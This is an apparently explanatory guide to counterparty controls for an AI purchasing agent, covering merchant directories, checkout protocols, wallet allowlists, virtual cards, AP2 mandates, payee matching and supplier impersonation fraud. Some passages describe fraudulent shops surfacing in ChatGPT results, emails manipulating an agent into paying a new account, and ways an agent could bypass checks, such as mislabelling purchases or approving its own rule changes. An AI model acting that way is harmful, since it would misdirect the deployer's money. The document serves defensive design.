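### Card networks and payment firms

On 10 June, Visa (2026) announced its directory, a list of agents and merchants it has verified as legitimate participants in "agentic commerce", meaning purchases through AI agents. In the announcement, Visa does not explain how it verifies a merchant or how often it repeats the check, and it does not offer buyers compensation. On the same day, Visa launched Agent Score, which shows merchants whether agents can navigate a website and complete a purchase there. Deployers could easily mistake the score for a measure of trust, but a fraudulent shop with a well-built checkout could score well.

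Shops that take cards have normally also passed an older check, in which an acquirer (the bank or payment firm that processes a merchant's card payments) decides whether to accept the merchant as a client. The acquirer has money at stake. When a cardholder wins a dispute, the cardholder's bank recovers the payment from the acquirer, which then has to recover it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer generally takes the loss.

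Paying by card therefore gives the wholesaler some protection even against a merchant that isn't listed in any directory. The wholesaler can dispute a payment for goods that never arrived or did not match their description, but must meet the deadline and show what it ordered and received. A company that pays by ordinary bank transfer usually has no comparable right.

### Marketplaces and payment platforms

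Marketplaces often check sellers more thoroughly. Chris Jones, who runs the payments consultancy PSE Consulting, says that Amazon, eBay and Airbnb check a seller's identity, business registration and payment flows when it joins, and monitor its behaviour afterwards (Vorniceanu, 2026). The law requires some of these checks. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act makes online marketplaces verify the tax number, bank account and contact details of high-volume sellers, and the European Union's Digital Services Act has similar rules. Both laws protect consumers, so they may not cover a marketplace that serves only businesses.

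Some marketplaces also refund buyers. Amazon's A-to-z Guarantee covers eligible purchases from outside sellers, and Alibaba.com's Trade Assurance covers orders that arrive late or do not match the contract. Such guarantees generally apply only to payments made through the platform. If a seller offers the purchasing agent 5% off for paying by bank transfer, the agent should refuse, because the wholesaler would save $4 on an $80 part but lose its refund rights.

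Other platforms now accept membership in place of a new check. According to Jones, PayPal automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants to sell through AI assistants. ConsumerAffairs' *PayPal links up with ChatGPT to provide instant checkout* describes a plan to connect tens of millions of merchants to ChatGPT, with PayPal's buyer protection. Digiday's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* reports that Shopify, which provides software for online shops, told its merchants that ChatGPT would become a sales channel for their stores by default. A shop's appearance in an AI assistant may therefore show only that it has an account with one of these companies.

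### Checkout protocols

A checkout protocol is a shared format that AI agents use to send orders to merchants' systems. OpenAI and the payment firm Stripe developed one called the Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, a way to buy inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, anyone may use the protocol, but only approved partners may use Instant Checkout. A merchant may therefore support the protocol without having passed any check.

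Under OpenAI's merchant documentation, a partner must show before going live that its system can update shipping options, handle a declined card and avoid creating the same order twice. OpenAI forbids deceptive practices and may ban a seller, but the launch tests don't check whether a seller is honest. The seller is the "merchant of record", the business that takes the payment and handles refunds and disputes, so OpenAI does not guarantee the sale.

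Google's arrangement is similar. Its Universal Commerce Protocol lets shoppers pay inside Google's AI search and its Gemini assistant. Google offers this checkout to selected merchants, who remain the sellers of record. *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* tells merchants to finish the technical work, fill in a form and wait for selection. Google also has a feature that buys from merchants' own websites on a customer's behalf, so a deployer that approves "purchases through Google" needs to specify which it means.

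OpenAI's list did not last long in its original form. Few people bought through Instant Checkout, and Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI decided to let merchants use their own checkouts. In November it began offering ChatGPT Wallet, which pays with a stand-in card number. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that these numbers work with existing checkouts and that the user approves each purchase. The cardholder's approval has in effect replaced merchant enrolment as the main control. The wallet is so far open only to some individual subscribers in the United States, but the change matters to companies too, because a deployer that had used Instant Checkout's list of merchants as its own allowlist would have needed a new one after six months.

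### Shared supplier databases

Business buyers have long used shared databases. Dun & Bradstreet sells credit files on companies, and firms such as Achilles collect suppliers' insurance certificates and safety records so that each customer doesn't have to ask for them separately. The Legal Entity Identifier system gives companies 20-character codes and publishes their registered names and addresses, which anyone can search for free.

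These databases save the wholesaler most of the work of collecting documents. Some fields come from an official register or an auditor's visit, but others repeat what the supplier wrote on a form, so the wholesaler should find out which fields someone verified, and when. In their contracts, operators usually disclaim liability for errors, so a database is better as evidence for a KYB check than as a replacement for one.

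### The Russell and Bromley clones

An AI assistant's shopping results can include fraudulent sellers, even when they look like a list of approved ones. In 2026 Ask Silver, a free British scam-checking service, asked ChatGPT for popular bags from the shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley. According to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026), the answer gave products, prices and links to sources, and some of the links led to fraudulent copies of the retailer's website, which advertised discounts of up to 80%. Ask Silver also found a fake site for the homeware chain Dunelm.

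Russell & Bromley was an easy target because it had gone into administration in January and the clothing company Next had bought it. Ask Silver, quoted in Futurism, explained that shoppers were still looking for an official website that no longer existed. Fraudsters set up several fake ones, with addresses such as russell-and-bromley.com. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* warns that such sites take payment for goods that never arrive, and that AI recommendations bring them hundreds of visitors a day.

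There is little evidence for the claim by National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, that criminals are "poisoning" AI models by planting malicious documents in their training data. Ask Silver described poisoning only as a possibility, and OpenAI responded by removing the sites from its search index, which suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT searched the web and found convincing pages. The test can't show how often this happens because it gives a few examples, not a rate.

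For a deployer, the lack of any check on the fraudsters matters more than the cause. They had not joined a marketplace or enrolled with OpenAI, and only needed ChatGPT's search to find their pages. The wholesaler's agent can use such results to discover suppliers, but it should take an approved supplier's web address from the allowlist, never from a search. When an approved supplier goes into administration, the wholesaler should suspend that supplier's entry until it knows who is trading under the name.

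### More checks on buyers than on sellers

In Vorniceanu's article, Jones argues that the case reflects a wider imbalance, in which payment companies have invested heavily in proving to merchants that a buying agent is genuine but have built almost nothing to prove to the agent that a merchant is genuine. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all released tools for verifying agents, and American Express also covers mistaken purchases by registered agents. Jones adds that a human shopper might hesitate at an odd web address, a safeguard that is lost when an agent buys on its own.

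Visa's own requirements support him. To use its agent payment service, a developer must become an approved participant, complete certification and security checks, and register the agent so that Visa can validate its signatures. Visa has published nothing as detailed about how a merchant enters the directory. In November 2026 it extended its Agentic Ready testing programme to merchants and payment firms, with more than 140 participants. Even the merchants' part of the programme is about checking the buyer, since Visa (2026) describes the purpose as assessing how participants can recognise, authenticate and process agents' transactions.

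When Visa announced its directory, it acknowledged that agents need confidence that they are dealing with legitimate merchants. Jones considers the directory the industry's closest approach to a check on sellers. Jones also says that membership determines whether agents on Visa's systems will deal with a merchant, but Visa's announcement contains no such rule. The American Bazaar reports that Visa's arrangement with ChatGPT allows purchases from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. A deployer should therefore not expect Visa to block unlisted merchants.

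The imbalance is real but probably smaller than Jones suggests. Acquirers already checked merchants before AI agents existed, and he acknowledges that they must inspect a merchant's website before accepting it. Agents were new, so the industry had to build checks on them from nothing. The larger gap comes earlier, when an assistant can recommend a shop that nobody has checked. Jones wants AI companies to verify a merchant's identity before recommending it, and acquirers to keep reviewing websites after the first inspection. His firm sells advice to payment companies and could profit from such work, but both measures would have made the Russell & Bromley fraud harder.

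### When approving a marketplace approves every seller

Suppose the wholesaler adds a marketplace with 50,000 sellers to its allowlist as a single supplier. The list grows from 240 entries to 241, but the agent can now buy from more than 50,000 firms. One of them may be the short-shipping carton seller that the wholesaler barred last year, now trading under a shop name.

The wholesaler's caps would also fail, because the marketplace, as an established supplier, could receive $15,000 a month in orders of up to $5,000. The agent could therefore place $5,000 orders with three strangers in one month. If each of those firms were in the trial tier instead, its first order would be capped at $500.

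On a marketplace, the limit has to apply to individual sellers. If the marketplace collects the money itself, every seller has the same payee identifier, so a rule based only on payment details cannot distinguish between them. The ordering software has to check the seller's marketplace account number before the agent buys, and it should do this for every order. Several sellers may offer the same item on one product page, and the marketplace may change which of them it shows first, so an agent that reorders cartons from a familiar page could end up buying from a new seller.

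The deployer can apply one of these rules:

- The agent may buy only goods that the marketplace itself sells. This is simple, but excludes most of the choice.
- The agent may buy only from seller accounts on the deployer's own list. This suits regular purchases, for which a KYB check is worth the cost.
- The agent may buy from any seller with, say, two years of trading on the marketplace, up to a small cap. This suits occasional purchases like the $80 part.

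Relying on PayPal or Shopify raises the same problem. A rule that approves "any shop that takes PayPal" is closer to a denylist than an allowlist, because it admits every merchant that PayPal has not yet removed.

### The gatekeeper's interests

Companies that keep these lists often earn money from each sale. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would charge merchants a small fee on every Instant Checkout purchase, but Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases so far. Such a fee gives the company a reason to admit more sellers, while refunds and lost trust give it a reason to be selective. Jones argues that marketplaces owe much of their value to careful checking.

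Alibaba.com's history shows that the first incentive can prevail. In 2011 the company disclosed that more than 2,300 sellers with its paid "gold supplier" status had defrauded buyers over two years. About 100 of its sales staff had let such sellers in, deliberately or through negligence. The company removed the sellers and its chief executive resigned, but only after buyers had relied on the status.

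A gatekeeper can also influence which approved seller gets the order. OpenAI said that Instant Checkout did not affect how it ranked products. But PPC Land reports that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* notes that Google and Amazon have faced accusations of favouring their own products or preferred merchants. OpenAI said it considered Instant Checkout for the shopper's convenience, and the reports do not show that anyone paid more as a result. The risk is greater for a purchasing agent than for a careful human buyer, because the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* often took the first offer they received. The wholesaler can limit this risk by having its agent compare prices from at least one source outside the platform.

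Borrowed lists are still a reasonable choice for small purchases. The wholesaler could add a marketplace tier to its policy, with caps of $200 per order and $1,000 a month. At $80 each, that would allow 12 purchases a month, or 144 a year for $11,520. If every purchase came from a different seller, checking all 144 sellers would cost $21,600. The agent would pay by card through the platform, and the software would still screen each seller's legal name against sanctions lists, because a marketplace's approval does not remove the wholesaler's liability. Once the wholesaler expects to spend more than about $1,000 a year with one seller, it should run its own KYB check and give that seller its own entry on the allowlist.

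## Enforcing the limit where money leaves

The wholesaler's tiers and caps have no effect until some piece of software applies them. That software can sit in four places:

| Where the limit sits | What the check can use | How a bad payment can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Everything the agent has read | The agent misreads the instruction, forgets it or decides that it does not apply |
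| The tool the agent calls to pay | Orders, delivery records, the allowlist and running totals | The agent pays some other way, or an intruder alters the tool |
| The wallet or card | The payee identifier, the amount and recent spending | The payee is on the list, but the purchase is wrong |
| The bank | The account number, the amount and who approved the payment | The payee is on the list, but the purchase is wrong |

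### Why a written instruction is only a request

Suppose the wholesaler tells its purchasing agent to pay only suppliers on the approved list. The language model reads this instruction along with the supplier's emails, the invoice and any web pages it has opened, and all of this text influences what it does next. The instruction makes a payment to an unlisted supplier less likely but cannot rule it out. Some agents in *ScamWorld* interpreted a spending limit as consent to unexpected fees. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* adds that a model may mistake a seller's response for permission to spend, or pay twice after an unexpected retry. It concludes that spending limits belong outside the model.

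Ordinary code outside the model compares the account number in a payment request with the number on the list and pays only if they match. A persuasive email claiming that the carton maker urgently needs its money in a different account might lead the model to request that payment. The code would still refuse it, because the account number doesn't match and the email has no effect on the check.

A check on payments works only if the agent can't spend money any other way. An agent with the bank password, or with access to a browser that has saved the company card, can bypass the check. The agent must also be unable to edit the list or raise a cap. And if the check relies on the agent's description of a purchase, the agent can get $1,200 of pallet wrap approved by calling it cartons. The software should take the product, price and supplier from the ordering system instead.

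Checks made closer to the point where money leaves are harder to bypass but can draw on less information. A wallet provider can refuse an unlisted address even when an intruder controls the wholesaler's server, but it doesn't know whether the cartons arrived. The wholesaler's own payment software can check the delivery record, but the same intruder could alter that software. The wholesaler should therefore run its detailed checks itself and also set a simple payee list and cap with its bank, card issuer or wallet provider.

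### One payment, step by step

The wholesaler's own checks can run in a policy service, a program that sits between the agent and the bank. Suppose the carton maker is in the approved tier, which allows $2,000 per order and $4,000 a month, and has received $1,900 so far this month. A $1,200 order has just arrived in full.

1. The purchasing agent asks the policy service to pay the invoice for that order. It has no means of sending the money itself.
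2. The service fetches the order from the ordering system and the carton maker's entry from the allowlist. It compares the account number on the invoice with the one in the entry. If they differ, it refuses and alerts the finance manager, because the change may be fraudulent.
3. It screens the carton maker against the sanctions lists and checks that the agent's mandate covers cartons from this supplier at this price.
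4. It adds the payment to the month's total. The result, $3,100, is below the $4,000 cap, so the service reserves the $1,200.
5. It pays, refuses or asks a person. If it pays, it uses the account number from the allowlist and records the bank's answer.

With a simple cap and no reservation, the agent could exceed the limit by submitting two $1,200 invoices at the same moment. Both checks could read a total of $1,900 and approve the payment, and the carton maker would receive $4,300 in the month. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reserves the money first for this reason. They are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the system, and present a design without test results.

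The design also protects human approvals. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the payment details, including the payee, account, amount and currency, and a person approves that fingerprint. Changing any of these details changes the fingerprint and requires a new approval, so an agent cannot get approval for one payment and submit another. Each approval covers a single payment and does not raise the agent's standing limit.

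In outline, the policy service's decision looks like this:

```
decide(request):
    order = find_order(request.order_number)
    if order is missing: return REFUSE

    supplier  = find_in_allowlist(order.supplier)
    mandate   = find_mandate(order)
    screening = screen_for_sanctions(supplier)
    if any of these is missing or out of date: return REFUSE

    if order.invoice_account != supplier.account: return REFUSE
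    if mandate does not cover this order: return REFUSE
    if screening shows a possible match: return ASK_A_PERSON
    if order.amount_due > supplier.order_cap: return ASK_A_PERSON

    while no other payment can change supplier.month_total:
        new_total = supplier.month_total + order.amount_due
        if new_total > supplier.month_cap: return ASK_A_PERSON
        supplier.month_total = new_total
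    return PAY

if decide() crashes or takes too long: REFUSE
```

The version above requires evidence that the supplier is approved, so it blocks payments when the supplier database is down. A rule that only refused payments to barred suppliers would allow them, because it would find no record of a bar. Blocking payments during an outage will also delay payments to honest suppliers, but the wholesaler places only about 20 orders per working day, and most invoices can wait a few hours.

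The connection can also fail after the service sends a payment but before the bank's answer arrives, leaving the service unsure whether the money has left. Blackburn and colleagues treat this as an unknown state, in which the software must check with the bank before it tries again. A unique reference number for each payment lets the bank recognise a repeated request. AWS's *ProcessPayment* accepts this reference but doesn't require it, so a developer should always include one. If the payment definitely failed, the service should release the reserved money.

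### x402 and agent wallets

A bank transfer suits a $1,200 carton invoice, but agents also make purchases worth a few cents, such as one look-up in a price database. x402 is a protocol for these small payments, named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". When the wholesaler's agent requests today's cardboard price, the data service's server returns code 402, a price and a wallet address. The agent's software has its wallet sign a payment, then resends the request with the signed payment attached. The server checks the payment, usually through a payment company called a facilitator, and then sends the data.

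The seller supplies the payee identifier during the sale, so the buyer needs a list to check it against. Fireblocks, which safeguards companies' digital assets, offers two. Fireblocks applies the destination allowlist, a list of wallet addresses, before signing a payment. The agent's own software applies the merchant-host allowlist, a list of web hosts the agent may pay. An intruder who takes over the agent's server could switch off the host list but not the address list. The address list also protects the buyer if an approved data service's website is hacked, because the hacker's wallet address would not be on it. The host list is still useful because it can stop the agent before it deals with an unknown site.

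Fireblocks warns that its agent software has no spending limit of its own. The software checks by default that the wallet holds enough money, but without a policy rule a funded wallet "pays whatever the merchant quotes". Fireblocks recommends a cap on each payment, for example $1 or less, an hourly or daily cap, and a small balance. Nobody can reverse these payments, but if the wholesaler keeps $50 in the wallet, it cannot lose more than $50 before the next top-up, even if every rule fails.

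Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lets a deployer restrict which addresses an agent's wallet may pay and which smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) it may use. Circle recommends a transfer limit plus a contract allowlist. This is not enough to restrict counterparties, because the contract allowlist does not apply to plain transfers. Unless the wholesaler adds a recipient allowlist, its agent can send USDC to anyone, up to the transfer limit.

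Circle's rules have other gaps that a deployer could easily overlook:

- Each address rule covers one blockchain. If the wholesaler sets up an allowlist on one and forgets another, the agent can pay strangers on the second.
- A wallet can approve another address to withdraw its tokens later. The contract allowlist does not check who receives this permission, although a recipient rule does for USDC. New rules also do not cancel earlier permissions, which their holders can use without going through Circle.
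- Circle confirms each rule change with a code sent to the email address for the agent's session. An agent that can read that mailbox could approve its own changes, so a person should control it.
- To edit a list, the deployer first resets the rules on that blockchain and then sets them again. The wholesaler should pause the agent in between.

Amazon's version, AgentCore payments, controls the amount more directly than the payee. AWS launched it as a preview in May and announced its general release on 18 August in *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The service lets agents pay for data and online tools through wallets from Coinbase or the Stripe company Privy. Each payment belongs to a session with a budget and an expiry time, and AWS checks the budget before the wallet signs the payment. AWS's *SessionLimits* defines only a maximum amount for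 the session, with no list of payees.

A deployer can restrict payees indirectly by making every paid service available through AWS's gateway. A separate policy engine there allows or refuses each call based on the agent, the tool and the details of the request. If the agent can also open other websites and pay them, only the budget limits those payments. AWS also offers agents a selection of paid services, but it chose them for popularity, availability and the quality of their descriptions, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. The selection is a convenient catalogue, but the wholesaler should not use it as an allowlist.

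### Virtual cards

For purchases from ordinary online shops, the deployer can give the agent a virtual card, a card number that an issuer creates for a particular purpose. The deployer can set a spending limit and expiry date, and many issuers can also lock the card to one merchant or to certain types of merchant. The issuer then declines any charge from a merchant whose details do not match the lock.

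Suppose the wholesaler needs the $80 tape dispenser part. It could issue a card that works once, at that seller, for up to $90 including delivery. If the agent entered the number on a fraudulent site, the issuer would decline the charge. Some issuers instead lock a card to whichever merchant charges it first, which protects the wholesaler much less, because an agent that first buys from a fraudulent shop locks the card to that shop.

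Card limits apply most reliably when the merchant asks the issuer to authorise a payment. The final charge can be higher than the authorised amount, as when a hotel adds a minibar bill, and some merchants can submit charges without asking first. The wholesaler should therefore also compare final charges with its orders.

### Can a signed mandate name the payee?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the limit into signed mandates that the agent presents when it buys. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for login standards, is taking over its standardisation.

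AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and the merchant verifies it. A payment mandate covers the payee, amount and payment method. The credential provider (the wallet or other service that supplies the payment details) verifies this mandate before releasing the details, and the merchant's payment processor checks it again.

A person who is present to approve the exact purchase signs both mandates in final form, which AP2 calls "closed". If the agent will buy alone, the person first signs "open" mandates that contain conditions. The agent later signs closed mandates for a particular purchase, and the verifiers check that these meet the conditions.

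AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires every closed payment mandate to name the payee and allows an open one to list permitted payees. An open checkout mandate may similarly list permitted merchants. The wholesaler could sign an open mandate that lets the agent buy only cartons, only from the carton maker, for up to $2,000, until tomorrow evening. If the agent then tried to buy from someone else, the credential provider would have to refuse.

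AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires verifiers to use ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even if they use AI elsewhere. The agent reveals only the parts of a mandate that a verifier needs, so the carton maker does not see the wholesaler's other suppliers.

The payee list is optional. An open mandate that contains only a price range lets the agent pay any merchant, so the wholesaler's software should refuse to sign a mandate without a list. AP2 identifies a merchant by an ID, a name and sometimes a website, but not by a bank account, so the credential provider or payment processor has to match those details to the account that receives the money.

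The documentation requires the payee to appear in the list but doesn't specify which details must match, and its example list omits the ID that its definition requires. One provider might compare IDs while another compares only names. Price ranges are in cents, but the example budget is written as 1000.00, so a developer who confused the two could set a cap a hundred times too high. The wholesaler should test how a provider matches payees and which units it uses for the cap before relying on it.

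AP2 was designed first for card payments, and bank transfers are still on its roadmap, so it does not yet replace the policy service for the wholesaler's invoices. The current specification also does not cover mandates that one agent passes to another.

### Where matching fails

All these controls depend on recognising the right payee, but they compare different details:

| Control | What it compares with the list | Who applies it |
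|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer rule | Account number | The bank |
| Virtual card | Merchant number or category | The card issuer |
| Circle | Wallet address on one blockchain | Circle |
| Fireblocks | Wallet address, and separately the web host | Fireblocks, and the agent's software for the host |
| AgentCore payments | Tool name and details of the call, if it goes through the gateway | AWS |
| AP2 | Merchant ID, name and website | The credential provider and payment processor |

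**Trading names** can cause a rule to block the right payee or accept the wrong one. Suppose the carton maker is registered as Dale & Moss Ltd, sells as Moss Cartons and appears on card statements as MOSSCTN ONLINE. A rule requiring an exact match with the registered name would block it. One that accepts any name containing "Moss" would also accept an unrelated Moss Packaging. Names in bank transfers give little protection in the United States, where the receiving bank may generally rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name belongs to someone else. The wholesaler should match account and merchant numbers, and use names only to help staff read the list.

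Web addresses need exact matching too. If the software checks only whether an address ends in "mosscartons.com", it will accept "cheapmosscartons.com", which anyone could register.

**Category codes** are four-digit numbers that tell card networks a merchant's main business. They are often too broad for a counterparty limit. A carton seller might share the code for "nondurable goods (not elsewhere classified)" with sellers of many unrelated products. The code also describes the shop, not the purchase, so an agent with a card restricted to office supply shops could still buy gift cards there and send the gift card numbers to anyone. A fraudster who opens a merchant account as a packaging seller would also get a permitted code. Categories are useful for excluding whole types of business, such as casinos, but the wholesaler needs merchant numbers to identify its suppliers.

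Small sellers often use a **shared payment processor**, which collects card payments for thousands of businesses. Charges from these sellers may begin with the processor's name, such as "PAYPAL *" or "SQ *" for Square. A rule that allows every charge beginning with "PAYPAL" approves far more sellers than the wholesaler intended. The rule should instead match the individual seller's number if the processor supplies one. If it doesn't, the wholesaler can issue a card for that one purchase, with a limit close to the purchase price.

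Some honest suppliers generate a new wallet address for every invoice to track who has paid, and some payment companies give each buyer a separate bank account number. A fixed allowlist blocks these payments. Staff may then get used to approving new addresses quickly, a habit that a fraudster could exploit. The wholesaler can ask the supplier for one permanent address, or the supplier can sign each new address with a digital key that the wholesaler recorded during vetting. The allowlist must also record the blockchain for each wallet address, because the same address on another blockchain may not belong to the supplier.

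After a failed match, as after a sanctions alert, the agent must not try the supplier's other names or accounts. The purchasing manager should find out why the match failed and correct the entry through the normal approval process. Otherwise, a quick exception for one invoice can become a permanent way around the list.

### What payment controls do not cover

None of these payment controls will stop the agent from emailing the wholesaler's customer list to an unlisted "supplier" or, as with the printed cartons, accepting a quote that binds the wholesaler. These actions need checks at the points where orders, messages and data leave:

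| What leaves | Where to apply the limit | Rule for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Ordering system | Issue order numbers only for listed suppliers |
| Contracts | Electronic signature account | Give the agent no permission to sign |
| Messages | Outgoing mail server | Send freely to listed suppliers, and send strangers only a standard quote request |
| Data | File permissions and web filter | Let the agent read only the current order and upload files only to approved sites |
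| Goods | Warehouse system | Release goods only for orders that meet the customer limits |

A quote request to a stranger should use a fixed template, with the ordering system filling in the product and quantity. If the agent could write freely, it might reveal customer names or other suppliers' prices when a dishonest seller asked for them.

A contract can also commit the wholesaler to later payments. An agent that signs up for a free trial may agree to monthly charges. The seller then collects these without a new request from the agent, so the policy service would not check them. The wholesaler can use a virtual card that expires when the trial ends, and many banks let a business list the companies that may collect money from its account. Cancelling the card does not necessarily cancel the subscription, so someone still has to end the contract.

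## Impersonation of approved parties

The payment software checks an account number against the wholesaler's list, which works only if the number on the list is right. Someone who pretends to be the carton maker gains little unless they get that number changed, because the money otherwise goes to the carton maker's real account.

### Ways to pose as an approved supplier

The cheapest way to impersonate an approved party is to use a lookalike domain. If the carton maker writes from mosscartons.com, a fraudster can register rnosscartons.com, where "rn" looks like "m". Software that compares the sender's domain with the one on the allowlist will catch the difference even if a person misses it. The mail system should make that comparison before the agent reads the message. Checking domains against the allowlist also protects against the fake shops that turn up in AI search results.

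A hijacked mailbox is harder to detect, because the message comes from the supplier's real account. A thief with the password can read old invoices, copy their layout and reply within an existing conversation. AFP (2026), an American association for corporate finance staff, quotes one affected company in a survey underwritten by the bank Truist. A scammer took over a key vendor's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed every approval step. The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and someone entered it in the system before the treasury department could confirm it.

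Cloned voices and video mainly threaten the people who oversee the agent. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were digital fakes. The wholesaler's purchasing agent works only by email, but a fraudster could use a cloned voice to call the finance manager who approves its exceptions.

An impostor can also pose as the deployer's staff. A message that seems to come from the finance manager might tell the purchasing agent to treat a new account as approved. The agent should not accept approvals by message, whoever appears to have sent them, and the policy service should recognise only approvals recorded in the purchasing system. Similarly, an attacker with stolen agent credentials can pose as one agent when dealing with another.

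Fraudsters impersonate customers too. Someone posing as an established customer with $5,000 of credit can have cartons sent to a new address and leave the real customer with the bill. A new delivery address therefore needs the same checks as a supplier's new bank account.

However a thief poses as a supplier, the fraud succeeds once someone at the wholesaler accepts a false change of bank details. The policy service then pays the thief, and enforcing the list more strictly makes that payment more reliable.

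### Three invoices of $40,000

Suppose the wholesaler has not yet adopted its policy. It has an allowlist and software that checks payments against it, but no caps, and one clerk can edit the list alone. Its largest supplier, a paper mill, sends a $40,000 invoice every month, and a thief has the password to the mill's mailbox.

| Date | What happens | What would have stopped the fraud at this step |
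|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The thief writes from the mill's mailbox that it has changed banks, and attaches a letter on its letterhead | A rule that the mill must sign such requests with a digital key |
| 3 March | The clerk calls the number in the email, and the thief confirms the change | A call to the number recorded during vetting |
| 3 March | The clerk puts the thief's account number on the allowlist | A second person who checks the change independently |
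| 4 March | The new entry takes effect | A waiting period, with a notice to the mill by phone or post |
| 31 March | The thief replaces the mill's invoice with an altered copy. The software finds that the account matches the list and pays $40,000 | The bank's name check, if the account is in another name |
| 30 April and 29 May | The software pays two more altered invoices | A call to the mill after the first payment, which would have limited the loss to $40,000 |
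| 12 June | The mill's accounts department phones to ask why it has not been paid | Nothing |

The thief had been deleting the mill's emailed reminders, so the fraud stayed hidden until someone made a phone call. By then the wholesaler had lost $120,000, and it probably still owed the mill the same amount. A court might make the mill bear part of the loss if the mill's carelessness let the thief into the mailbox.

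The purchasing agent made no mistake in this story. The mill was an approved supplier, the orders were genuine and the paper arrived. Spending caps would also have given little protection, because $40,000 was the usual monthly sum. An approver who saw that sum next to a familiar name would probably have approved it.

### How much companies lose

In American crime statistics, these cases fall under business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as a supplier, manager or other trusted contact to obtain a payment. In 2025, victims reported $3 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and only investment fraud cost more. Most of the money moved by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

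Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives 21,442 complaints and nearly $2.8 billion in losses for 2024, or about $130,000 per complaint. The wholesaler's $120,000 would be ordinary. The true average loss is probably lower, since companies have less reason to report small losses to the FBI.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) separately counts invoice and mandate scams, in which a victim tries to pay a real supplier or tradesperson and a criminal redirects the money. Losses fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest in the series. Business accounts lost £28.0 million of the 2025 total, in 1,217 cases. That is about £23,000 per case, roughly the same as in 2020, so businesses lost less because fewer of them fell for the scam.

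British businesses recovered £10.6 million of that £28.0 million, or 38%, while personal customers recovered about 71% of their losses. Businesses recovered less partly because the rules requiring banks to reimburse victims cover only individuals, charities and the smallest businesses. They would not cover a British company as large as the wholesaler.

Impersonation attempts are far more common than losses from them. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations in AFP's survey experienced business email compromise in 2025, up from 63% the year before. The survey received 465 responses from treasury staff in January 2026. Its sponsor, Truist, sells fraud protection, although AFP states that it alone was responsible for the questions and conclusions. In AFP's previous survey, 60% of respondents mentioned criminals posing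 as vendors and 49% mentioned criminals posing as senior executives. Only 7% of the organisations that faced payment fraud in 2025 reported an attempt with a deepfaked voice or video.

### What each defence does

**Calling back** means phoning the supplier on a number the wholesaler already holds. It would have ended the paper mill fraud on 3 March, and it defeats a cloned voice because the wholesaler makes the call. In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations said they verify transfer requests this way, and 63% rated it "very effective", the highest share for any of the eight email fraud controls. These ratings are the opinions of people who run the controls, and AFP did not measure how much fraud the calls prevented.

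When a business calls to confirm new bank details, the source of the phone number matters more than the call itself. One respondent's accounts department received new bank details by email from someone posing as a client, and called the number in that email to confirm them. The company avoided losing money only by luck. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded another payment, the fraudulent account could not accept wire transfers.

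A thief can prepare for a call-back by announcing a new phone number, which looks harmless, then waiting a month before asking to change the bank details. Phone numbers, contact names and email addresses on the allowlist therefore need the same protection as account numbers. If a tenth of the wholesaler's 240 suppliers changed their bank details each year and each call-back took half an hour, the calls would take 12 hours a year, or about $600 of staff time.

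**Name matching** happens at the bank. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the version banks must now offer for euro transfers. Before the money leaves, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. The answer is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". After a close match, the payer sees the account holder's actual name.

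The best result comes from an early Dutch trial at Rabobank, which introduced its name check in September 2017 and nine months later reported 70% less invoice fraud and half as many transfers to the wrong account, according to BioCatch's *Confirmation of Payee Effective Against Fraud*. BioCatch sells fraud detection, and the figures cover one bank with no comparison group. Some thieves may have switched to customers of other Dutch banks, most of which did not adopt the check until later in 2018.

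The payments operator Pay.UK reports in *Shaping payments in Australia* that British claims for payments to an incorrect account have fallen by 59%, as a share of transfers, since name checks began in 2020. That drop mostly reflects fewer honest mistakes. British invoice fraud has also fallen, but comparable fraud figures only begin in 2020, so there is no baseline from before name checks. UK Finance attributes part of the fall in fraud to customer education.

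Innocent mismatches make the warning less effective. *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg’s financial sector*, by the country's bankers' association, ABBL, reports that 60% of transfers in the first results produced a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while the other 7% could not be checked. In France, Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports 80% full or partial matches in the first month. If 14% of the wholesaler's 5,000 payments a year produced no match, staff would see 700 warnings a year and soon learn to ignore them. ABBL attributes the results largely to how accurately payers record names, so the wholesaler can prevent most false warnings by recording each supplier's exact account name once, during vetting.

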